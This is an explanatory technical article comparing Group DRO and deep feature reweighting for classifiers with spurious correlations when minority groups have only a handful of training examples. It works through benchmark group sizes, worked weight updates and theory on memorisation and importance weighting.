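# Evaluating DFR and Group DRO when minority groups have only a handful of training examples

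## What are Group DRO and DFR meant to correct, and how few is a handful?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) and deep feature reweighting (DFR) are two standard methods for correcting a classifier that relies on a spurious correlation. A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to it. For example, most photographs of ducks show water, so a network can label most of them correctly by recognising the water and then fail on a duck in a wood. The bird itself is the *core feature*, which defines the label.

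Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this example into a test called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, with the remaining 5% of each on the opposite background. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, still use the same example to explain the problem before presenting a new method.

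A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, which are rare in the training data and don't follow the correlation between bird type and background.

Standard training pays no attention to groups. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

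$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly the network does on example $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images carry only 1.2% of the weight in the average. A rule based only on the background would label 95% of the training images correctly. The *base model* is the network that ERM produces, before any correction.

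### Overall accuracy, AGA and WGA

The failure is easy to miss because the usual test score is an average too. Suppose a test set has 5,000 images, with 98% of each bird type on its usual background. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2,450 | 2,449 | 99.96% |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 1 | 2% |
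| Waterbirds on water | 2,450 | 2,448 | 99.92% |
| All images | 5,000 | 4,900 | 98% |

This classifier has an overall accuracy of 98% even though it has learned almost nothing about birds. Its *worst-group accuracy* (WGA), the lowest accuracy among the groups, is 2%. Its *average group accuracy* (AGA), the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, is 51.5%, about what random guessing would achieve.

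$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g \qquad\qquad \text{AGA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{acc}_g$$

WGA matters because it is a lower bound on overall accuracy if the group proportions change after deployment but the kind of images within each group stays the same. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by the group proportions, so it cannot fall below the lowest group accuracy. It equals that minimum when all new images come from the worst group.

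AGA gives no such floor, since it is the same for four groups at 75% as for three groups at 100% and a fourth at zero. Delzer and Bender (2026), whose *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* is the study closest to the present question, still rank corrections by AGA because it makes no assumption about which group matters most. They report WGA beside it. Most other papers use WGA as their main score. Many also print an "average" or "mean" accuracy next to WGA on Waterbirds, which is easy to mistake for AGA. That figure usually weights each group by its share of the training data, so it behaves like the 98% in the table.

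Real networks fail in the same direction as the invented one, but less completely. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy and a WGA of 60.0%. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which introduced DFR, reports 98.1% and 74.9% for the same type of network trained with ERM on the same benchmark. The two averages differ by less than a point and the two WGAs by almost fifteen, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how the worst group fares. The size of any "improvement over ERM" also depends a good deal on which ERM result is used as the baseline.

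Group DRO and DFR both try to raise WGA. Group DRO trains the network to minimise the loss on the group where it currently does worst, rather than the average loss over all examples. DFR keeps the features that the base model has learned and retrains only the last layer, which combines those features into a decision, on data with equal numbers from every group. Both methods need a group label for each example they use.

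### How small the minority groups are

Three more datasets are common in this literature. CelebA contains celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. The spurious feature is gender, and blond men are rare. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never" and "nothing", which are overrepresented in the contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote them. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity.

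*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the count of every group in all four. The table shows the rarest groups, with the 2026 study in the last row.

| Dataset | Minority group | Training examples | Share of training set | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 |
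| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows, has negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 |
| MultiNLI | Neither, has negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 |
| CivilComments | Toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 |
| Delzer and Bender | Each minority group | 8 | 1.0% | 2 |

(Anyone who checks the Waterbirds row against Kirichenko and colleagues will find the same four group sizes in reverse order, so that the 56 falls to landbirds on water. The assignment in the table agrees with Sagawa and colleagues.)

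A handful here means about ten examples or fewer. Delzer and Bender chose their setting partly because, by their account, earlier successes had several hundred minority examples in the training data. CelebA and MultiNLI have more than that, but the smaller minority group in Waterbirds has only 56. Eight examples is a sevenfold reduction from Waterbirds, the hardest standard benchmark, and a more than 170-fold reduction from CelebA.

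In a group of eight images, one labeling error affects an eighth of the group, so each image matters much more than it does in CelebA's larger groups.

### Correlation strength and example count

The shares in the table are nearly all around 1%, and the counts run from eight to almost two thousand at that same share. People often describe a dataset by the strength of its correlation ("95% spurious", "98% spurious") as if that fixed how little minority data there is. It does not. If $N$ is the size of the training set, $p$ the share of it that belongs to a class, and $\rho$ the share of that class with its usual spurious feature, the minority group of the class has

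$$n_{\min} = N \cdot p \cdot (1 - \rho)$$

examples. With two equal classes and a 99% correlation, a million training examples leave 5,000 in each minority group. With a 98% correlation, which is weaker, 800 examples leave eight.

In Waterbirds, 5.0% of the waterbirds are on land, and in CelebA, 5.7% of the blond people are men. By this measure, the correlations within the affected classes are almost equally strong, but CelebA has 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds has waterbirds on land.

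The strength of the correlation and the minority count plausibly do different harm. A strong correlation makes the shortcut more useful during ERM training, which affects what the base model learns. A low count limits what any method can learn about the minority group. For example, eight waterbirds on land may include no gulls. An experiment that moves from Waterbirds to 98% correlation and eight examples changes both at once, so you can't tell from a poor result alone which change caused it.

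A third, easily overlooked number is how many minority examples the correction step uses. Group DRO usually trains on the whole training set, which for Waterbirds includes 56 waterbirds on land. In their main DFR experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues instead retrained the last layer on validation data, which includes 133. DFR therefore had more than twice as many images of the rarest group in the best-known comparison on this benchmark (Group DRO also used the validation set, but only for tuning). On CelebA, Group DRO has more minority examples, with 1,387 blond men compared with 182 for DFR.

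The figure of 133 also results from the benchmark's design. Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They could do this only because they were making the images themselves, and they warned that tuning for WGA would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. If the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds validation set had the same proportions as the training set, about 14 of them would show waterbirds on land, rather than 133.

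Hill and colleagues also came close to that situation. On Waterbirds, they set aside a fifth of the training data for retraining the last layer, which would include about 11 of the 56 examples in the smallest group. So even on a familiar benchmark, the correction step can have only about a dozen examples from that group, depending on where the experimenter takes them from. A DFR result on Waterbirds is based on 133 such examples in one paper and might be based on 11 in another.

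### Why small groups arise in practice

Researchers cite medical imaging most often, and there the cause is frequently just that a disease is common in one place and rare in another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. A neural network correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

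The hospital is then a spurious feature. Zech and colleagues ranked the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone and reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Here the minority group is pneumonia patients at a hospital where pneumonia is rare. NIH had 1,353 pneumonia images, about the size of CelebA's minority group. Indiana had only 39 among its 3,807 images, and at that rate a department that collected 800 X-rays would expect eight. Zech and colleagues also built artificial cohorts with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals. In the most uneven cohort, only ten of one hospital's patients (0.1%) had pneumonia, with about seven of them in the 70% of the data used for training.

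Delzer and Bender point out that medical images are also scarce and expensive to obtain, and that sites differ in their protocols and machines. One of their datasets, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph tissue from hospitals whose slides differ visibly in colour. If one hospital mostly screens healthy people and another mostly treats cancer, the slide's tint predicts the diagnosis, and tumours in the first hospital's tint are rare. But Delzer and Bender created the eight-example groups by subsampling. The only dataset they used unaltered, 1,507 images of ovarian follicles in which size is a misleading cue for maturity, has 117 images in its smallest group, or roughly 94 after they set aside a fifth for validation and testing. Groups of ten or fewer are plausible for a rare condition at a single site, but they are not typical of published medical datasets.

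In other cases the patients exist but data collection misses them. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 open datasets containing 106,950 images. Of the 14 that reported a country of origin, 11 drew only on Europe, North America and Oceania, and darker skin was substantially under-represented. A later review of reviews, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), counted 35 public datasets and found the same geographical skew. It also found that rare cancers were under-represented.

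Poor results on such groups are easy to miss. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) reports gaps of more than 20% in some cases between average performance and performance on a neglected subset, and notes that larger subsets can dominate scores over a whole test set. It recommends testing each subset separately, which requires a record of which subset each example belongs to. In dermatology that record is mostly missing. Wen and colleagues found a skin type for 2,236 images, 2.1% of the total, and only three of the 35 datasets in the later review have skin tone annotations. Until somebody annotates the rest, neither Group DRO nor DFR can place those images in a group defined by skin tone, so the correction step may have no minority examples to use even when the archive contains plenty.

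## How does Group DRO work, and why can it overfit small groups?

Group DRO replaces the average over examples in the ERM objective with a maximum over groups. If group $g$ has $n_g$ training examples and $L_g(\theta)$ is their mean loss, the method looks for

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

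This objective does not depend on group size. If eight waterbirds on land have the highest mean loss, they alone determine its value, and 392 landbirds on land contribute nothing. But the objective includes only the loss on those eight training images, and the loss on new waterbirds on land may be much higher. Sagawa and colleagues call this difference the generalisation gap. Group DRO does not directly reduce this gap, which causes most of the trouble with small groups.

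### The algorithm, with one update worked out

The obvious way to minimise a maximum is to train only on whichever group is currently worst. An earlier version of Group DRO picked the worst group at every step in this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They rewrote the maximum as a weighted sum, with group weights $q_g$ that are never negative and add up to one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

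This is the same problem, because the sum is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group. The difference is that the weights can now move gradually. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the loss $L_g$ of every group.
2. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

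The table shows this for 800 images, with invented losses, equal starting weights and $\eta_q = 0.1$. The last column shows the weights after ten steps if the losses did not change.

| Group | Images | Loss | exp(0.1 × loss) | Weight before | Weight after one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 392 | 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.091 |
| Landbirds on water | 8 | 0.9 | 1.094 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.202 |
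| Waterbirds on land | 8 | 2.0 | 1.221 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.607 |
| Waterbirds on water | 392 | 0.2 | 1.020 | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.100 |

One step changes the weights little, but the multiplications compound. After ten steps, the eight waterbirds on land hold 61% of the weight, or 7.6% per image. A single landbird on land holds 0.023%, so each of the eight counts about 330 times as much. Under ERM, every image has the same weight of 0.125%. In real training the losses would also change, and a group's weight grows more slowly as the network learns to classify it.

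Computing every group's loss on the full dataset at each step would be slow, so in practice Group DRO estimates the losses from small batches. A random batch of 128 (the size Sagawa and colleagues used for images) would miss any given eight-image group about a quarter of the time. Sampling the four groups equally ensures that each batch includes every group, but then each batch draws 32 images of waterbirds on land from only eight, so each image appears about four times per step.

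Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the algorithm worked well in their experiments and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. With a convex loss, some set of fixed group weights also always gives the same answer as Group DRO, but with a non-convex loss there may be no such weights.

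### Why the first results showed so little gain

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. They first trained the models to convergence with both methods, using ordinary settings. Then they tried two kinds of regularisation, here meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly.

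One was strong weight decay, a penalty $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the size of the parameters, with $\lambda$ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which cut the number of passes through the training data from 300 to one on Waterbirds, from 50 to one on CelebA, and from 20 to three on MultiNLI. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

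| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight decay | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
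| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With ordinary settings, both methods classified practically every training example correctly, in every group. When a network does this with high confidence, its average loss and worst-group loss are both near zero, so it is close to the optimum of both objectives. The loss then gives almost no gradient, which is called *loss saturation*. Group DRO can still change its group weights, but they multiply gradients that are close to zero. A Group DRO run that starts from a trained network can begin in this state.

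Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO brought no improvement here. That matches their results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds Group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM. So the group weights evidently had some effect on that network before it fit every training example.

Regularisation had opposite effects on ERM and Group DRO. A regularised network has to make some training errors. Under ERM, these fell on the rare groups, where they add least to the average loss, and test WGA on Waterbirds dropped from 60.0% to 21.3% with strong weight decay. Group DRO prevents this by minimising the worst group's loss, and its WGA rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 86.7% on CelebA. Under early stopping, it lost one to three points of average accuracy.

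When Sagawa and colleagues changed the weight decay, they also cut the learning rate by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA to keep training stable. On MultiNLI, none of the seven weight decay strengths they tried improved WGA, and only early stopping helped.

They then ran a broader comparison, choosing the best weight decay and stopping point for each method on validation data. It included upweighting, which samples each group equally often throughout training. On Waterbirds, WGA was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for upweighting and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Most of the gain on these image datasets came from balancing the groups, and Group DRO's changing weights added another three to six points. On MultiNLI, however, upweighting scored 64.8%, slightly worse than ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

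In a supplementary CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues divided the data into 64 groups using hair colour and five other attributes. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups dropped from 86.7% to 78.9%. Smaller groups may have contributed to the drop, but the experiment also replaced gender with lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, so it can't isolate the effect of group size.

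### The size adjustment

Even with strong weight decay, the generalisation gap was uneven. On Waterbirds, the smallest group was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Two groups with the same training loss can therefore have quite different test losses, and the plain objective treats them as equals. Sagawa and colleagues added a term that grows as the group shrinks:

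$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The experimenter chooses the constant $C$. The square root comes from general statistical bounds on overfitting, in which the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. This is a rule of thumb, so the actual gap for a given network may differ.

The term adds $C/\sqrt{8} = 0.354C$ to the loss of a group of eight examples and $0.051C$ to the loss of a group of 392. The small group therefore counts as the worse one until its training loss is $0.303C$ below that of the large group.

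On Waterbirds, the adjustment worked best with $C = 2$, which raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were smaller, WGA rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. When Sagawa and colleagues set $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too strong, and it helped the small groups but hurt the large ones.

Those values of $C$ don't transfer to groups with only a handful of examples. The difference between the adjustments for the smallest and largest groups in Waterbirds is $0.117C$, which is 0.23 at $C = 2$ and 0.47 at the excessive $C = 4$. With groups of 8 and 392 images, the difference is already 0.61 at $C = 2$. The adjusted losses of the two groups are then equal when the model fits the 8 images perfectly and has a loss of 0.61 on the 392. A loss of 0.61 means giving the correct label a probability of about 54%, hardly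 better than guessing between two classes. An experimenter would have to use validation data to choose a smaller $C$. Delzer and Bender had two validation images in a minority group, so the measured accuracy for that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The adjustment can help when a regularised network can't fit everything, because it shifts the fit towards the groups where training loss is the least reliable guide to test loss. But it can't add information about a group. It pushes the network to fit the eight images more closely, which the network can do by learning to recognise waterbirds or by picking up on details of those eight photographs. The adjustment also helps little after saturation, because $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ does not depend on $\theta$ and so has no gradient of its own. Some later extensions of Group DRO instead treat the distribution within each group as uncertain.

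### Why a large network may memorise the minority

Perfect training accuracy does not by itself explain the low WGA, because a network could in principle fit every training image by recognising birds, and it would then do well on all four groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) asked why large, *overparameterised* models, which have more than enough parameters to fit all their training data, learn a different solution.

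In one set of experiments, researchers varied the size of the model and trained it with fixed weights that gave each group the same total influence. This method is related to Group DRO but simpler. On CelebA, they used a ten-layer ResNet at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group and had the best worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the test set, 74.4%. Wide networks made no training errors, but their test WGA fell below 40%.

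In one experiment on Waterbirds, only a linear classifier was trained, using random combinations of fixed image features from a pretrained network. With 90 combinations, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 73.4%. Models large enough to fit all the training data reached 57.6% at best. So even with fixed features, WGA fell when the classifier had thousands of inputs.

In both cases the smallest group had the highest test error despite zero training error. The model had fitted that group's images by *memorisation*, using details peculiar to each image that don't help on new examples of the group.

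#### The simulation

To find the cause, the 2020 team generated 3,000 artificial examples. Each had 100 core values scattered around the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious values scattered around the spurious attribute with a variance of 1. The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of examples, which left 150 examples in each of the two minority groups. The best small model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models levelled off at about 45%.

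A large model achieved the best WGA when the researchers either replaced the spurious values with noise or made the majority and minority groups equal in size. Large models did badly only when the majority group was big enough and the spurious feature was clean enough relative to the core feature.

Their explanation is that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorisation, which a rough count illustrates. The average of an example's 100 core values has the opposite sign to its label 15.9% of the time, so a model that relies only on the core feature has to memorise about 476 of the 3,000 examples. The spurious values identify the spurious attribute almost without error, so a model that relies on them has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. If the groups were equal in size, a model that relied on the spurious values would have to memorise 1,500 examples, and relying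 on the core feature would require less memorisation.

For 800 images with eight in each minority group, the same count gives 127 examples to memorise if the model relies on the core feature and 16 if it relies on the shortcut. That is a ratio of about 8 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 in the simulation. But this assumes that the core feature is wrong as often as the simulated one. If the shape of the bird identified every training image correctly, relying on it would require no memorisation, and the argument wouldn't explain why a model would favour the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. They suggest that in other cases a model might favour the shortcut because the core feature is more complex, which their analysis doesn't cover.

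#### The construction behind the proof

The 2020 paper also proves a version of this result for linear classifiers. Each input has one core number, one spurious number and $N$ numbers that are pure noise. When $N$ is very large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can then correct its prediction on one example by putting weight in the direction of that example's noise, with almost no effect on the others. One can therefore measure memorisation as the weight the classifier puts on the noise of individual training examples.

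Training such a classifier for long enough leads to the separator with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest overall weights that still classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Every memorised example adds to the norm. Sagawa and colleagues showed that some separator using the spurious but not the core feature satisfies

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

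while every separator using the core but not the spurious feature satisfies

$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples, $n_{\min}$ the number in the minority groups, $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ the typical squared length of a noise vector, and the $\gamma$s are constants. The first bound grows with $n_{\min}$ and the second with $n$, so the model that uses the shortcut has the smaller norm when the minority is a small enough share of the data. Under the conditions of the theorem, WGA is then at most 33%. With unlimited data and no noise features that the model could use to memorise examples, WGA exceeds 75%.

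The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and a majority share of at least 2,000 in 2,001, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples. It shows that the mechanism exists, and the first bound indicates that memorising gets easier as minority examples become fewer. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for a group of eight examples.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), a later theoretical paper, analyses how ERM without reweighting picks up spurious features in regression, where the model predicts a number rather than a class. It proves that some reliance on these features can lower the test loss as long as new data resemble the training data. This suggests that relying on a shortcut isn't always a by-product of memorisation.

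If a large majority causes the problem, removing most of it should help. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds, and trained with ERM on the remaining images. On this data, larger models had better WGA. A large network reached 84.9% on CelebA, compared with 74.4% for the best reweighted one. If the smallest group had eight images, the same procedure would leave 32 images across the four groups.

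### Why weights stop mattering once the data are fitted

A second argument concerns the weights themselves. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer had a clear relation to the weights for most ratios.

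The networks' predictions often matched even on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a given test image. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the second doesn't use votes. Weight decay restored part of the weighting's effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

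Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) had already developed the theory for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. If a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, training keeps lowering the usual cross-entropy loss (logistic loss, for two classes) by scaling up the classifier's parameters, but the loss never reaches zero. The direction of the parameters, which alone determines the predicted label, gradually approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

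That max-margin boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how many copies of each there are. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights then have no effect. Giving an example a weight of 49 is the same as including it 49 times, and the extra copies don't move the boundary.

The formula for the loss shows how the effect wears off. For an example that the model classifies correctly by a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. With a weight $w$ it becomes

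$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

So a weight of 49, the ratio between groups of 392 and 8, has the same effect as reducing the example's margin by $\ln 49 \approx 3.9$. This reduction is large when margins are around 2 but small when they are around 100. However, in the result of Soudry and colleagues, margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising the smallest margins to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as raising them to 10. The weights can therefore still influence a network long after it reaches 100% training accuracy. This may partly explain why Group DRO kept its 17-point lead on Waterbirds.

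#### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so a proof for fixed weights doesn't automatically apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to methods that keep changing the weights, including Group DRO.

Their clearest demonstration uses six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1, and a linear model with 784 parameters. They trained the model with squared loss using ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO. All three runs reached zero training loss and ended at the same parameters. Whatever the weights, each gradient step adds some combination of the six images to the parameters, and only one such combination fits all six labels exactly. Weighting the single minority example more heavily therefore made no difference to the final model.

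With a weight decay strength of 0.1, the three runs still converged to the same parameters. At a strength of 10 they ended at different parameters, but the training loss no longer reached zero. Zhai and colleagues proved a general version for very wide networks with squared loss. They showed that if regularisation still allows a training loss below $\epsilon$, the outputs end up within roughly $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of those from unregularised ERM. To make a substantial difference, regularisation therefore has to be strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data almost perfectly, as it was in the 2019 experiments.

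#### What the argument depends on

The argument holds only under several conditions, and each points to a way around it.

The effect of the weights fades only if the model can fit all its training data and training continues long after it does. Early stopping or strong weight decay breaks these conditions. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) found that the weights affect how fast training converges on linearly separable data, but when no linear rule can separate the data, they also change the solution. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern in its experiments, with the effect fading on separable synthetic data and on CIFAR-10.

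The proof also requires the group weights to settle at values above zero. Group DRO's update makes this likely, because the multipliers $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$ approach one as the losses approach zero, and Zhai and colleagues saw the weights settle in their digit experiment. With the size adjustment, the terms $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ remain as the losses approach zero. If these terms enter the weight update, they keep moving weight towards the smallest groups, so this part of the proof no longer applies.

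The proofs cover linear models and extremely wide networks whose features barely change during training. For the usual classification loss, Zhai and colleagues' result for wide networks also requires some weight decay. Ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 satisfy none of these conditions exactly. Soudry and colleagues add that other training algorithms, such as Adam, lead to a different solution from plain gradient descent. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, though, the importance weights lost their effect with Adam too.

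The last condition is the shape of the loss. Wang and colleagues showed that the weights lose their influence because cross-entropy falls off exponentially at large margins. They replaced its tail with one that falls off like $1/m^{\alpha}$, where $m$ is the margin and $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and proved that the final boundary then depends on the weights for linear models.

They tested this on 2% of CelebA, which left only 33 examples in the smallest group. They trained ResNet-50 past 100% training accuracy with ten random seeds per setting and measured accuracy on equal numbers from each group, so the score was in effect AGA. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but gave a statistically significant gain with the new loss. Combining the new loss with Group DRO gave a WGA 8 points higher than combining Group DRO with a competing modified loss. A group of 33 is still about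 four times as large as a group of eight, but it is closer to a handful than any group in the standard benchmarks.

### Collapse during long training

If weights help early and stop helping later, WGA should rise and then fall during a long run. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports such a fall, although with class balancing instead of group balancing. In CelebA, for example, class balancing gives blond and non-blond people equal influence and ignores gender. It needs no group labels, but it helps a rare group only if that group's class is also rare.

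They compared three ways of balancing classes. *Upsampling* draws examples of the rarer class more often, *upweighting* multiplies their loss, and *subsetting* discards examples of the larger class until both classes are the same size. They fine-tuned modern pretrained networks without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

When LaBonte and colleagues used upsampling or upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (WGA) collapsed during training and ended up "no better than ERM", according to their conference poster. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men, because training repeats or upweights those examples so heavily. Stopping training early at a well-chosen point appeared to prevent the collapse.

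CelebA and CivilComments collapsed, but Waterbirds did not collapse in the same way even though its minority groups are by far the smallest of the three, so the number of minority examples does not explain where the collapse happened. CelebA and CivilComments have stronger class imbalances (5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1) than Waterbirds (3.3 to 1), so class balancing puts larger weights on their rarer classes. Heavily weighted groups can evidently overfit even with thousands of examples.

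Subsetting avoids the repetition but can throw away minority examples. In Waterbirds, cutting the 3,682 landbirds to 1,113, the number of waterbirds, also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and WGA fell. In CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the rarer class, so subsetting keeps all of them and was the best method there, with a WGA of 74.1%.

To remedy this, LaBonte and colleagues propose *mixture balancing*, which combines subsetting and upsampling. It discards part of the larger class, then upsamples the smaller one to make up the remaining difference. At a ratio of 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, it keeps 2,226 landbirds, including about 111 on water, and draws each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under upsampling alone. This gave a WGA of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3 to 1 was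 best, with a WGA of 77.6%. On CelebA, mixture balancing reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting. The WGA figures are averages over only three runs, so the 1.2-point difference on Waterbirds is weak evidence of an improvement.

The class-balancing methods would have no effect on a dataset with groups of 392, 8, 8 and 392, because both classes already have 400 examples. Balancing the groups would give each minority image 49 times the weight of a majority image. On CelebA, a factor of 5.7 was enough for a collapse. LaBonte and colleagues did not test weights that large or groups that small.

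## How does DFR retrain the last layer from a small balanced set?

Group DRO gives minority groups more weight while the whole network trains, but this weighting loses its effect once the network fits every example. DFR trains the network as usual, then refits only the last layer on a small group-balanced *reweighting set*. Jo and colleagues call last-layer retraining a dominant design choice in recent work on spurious correlations.

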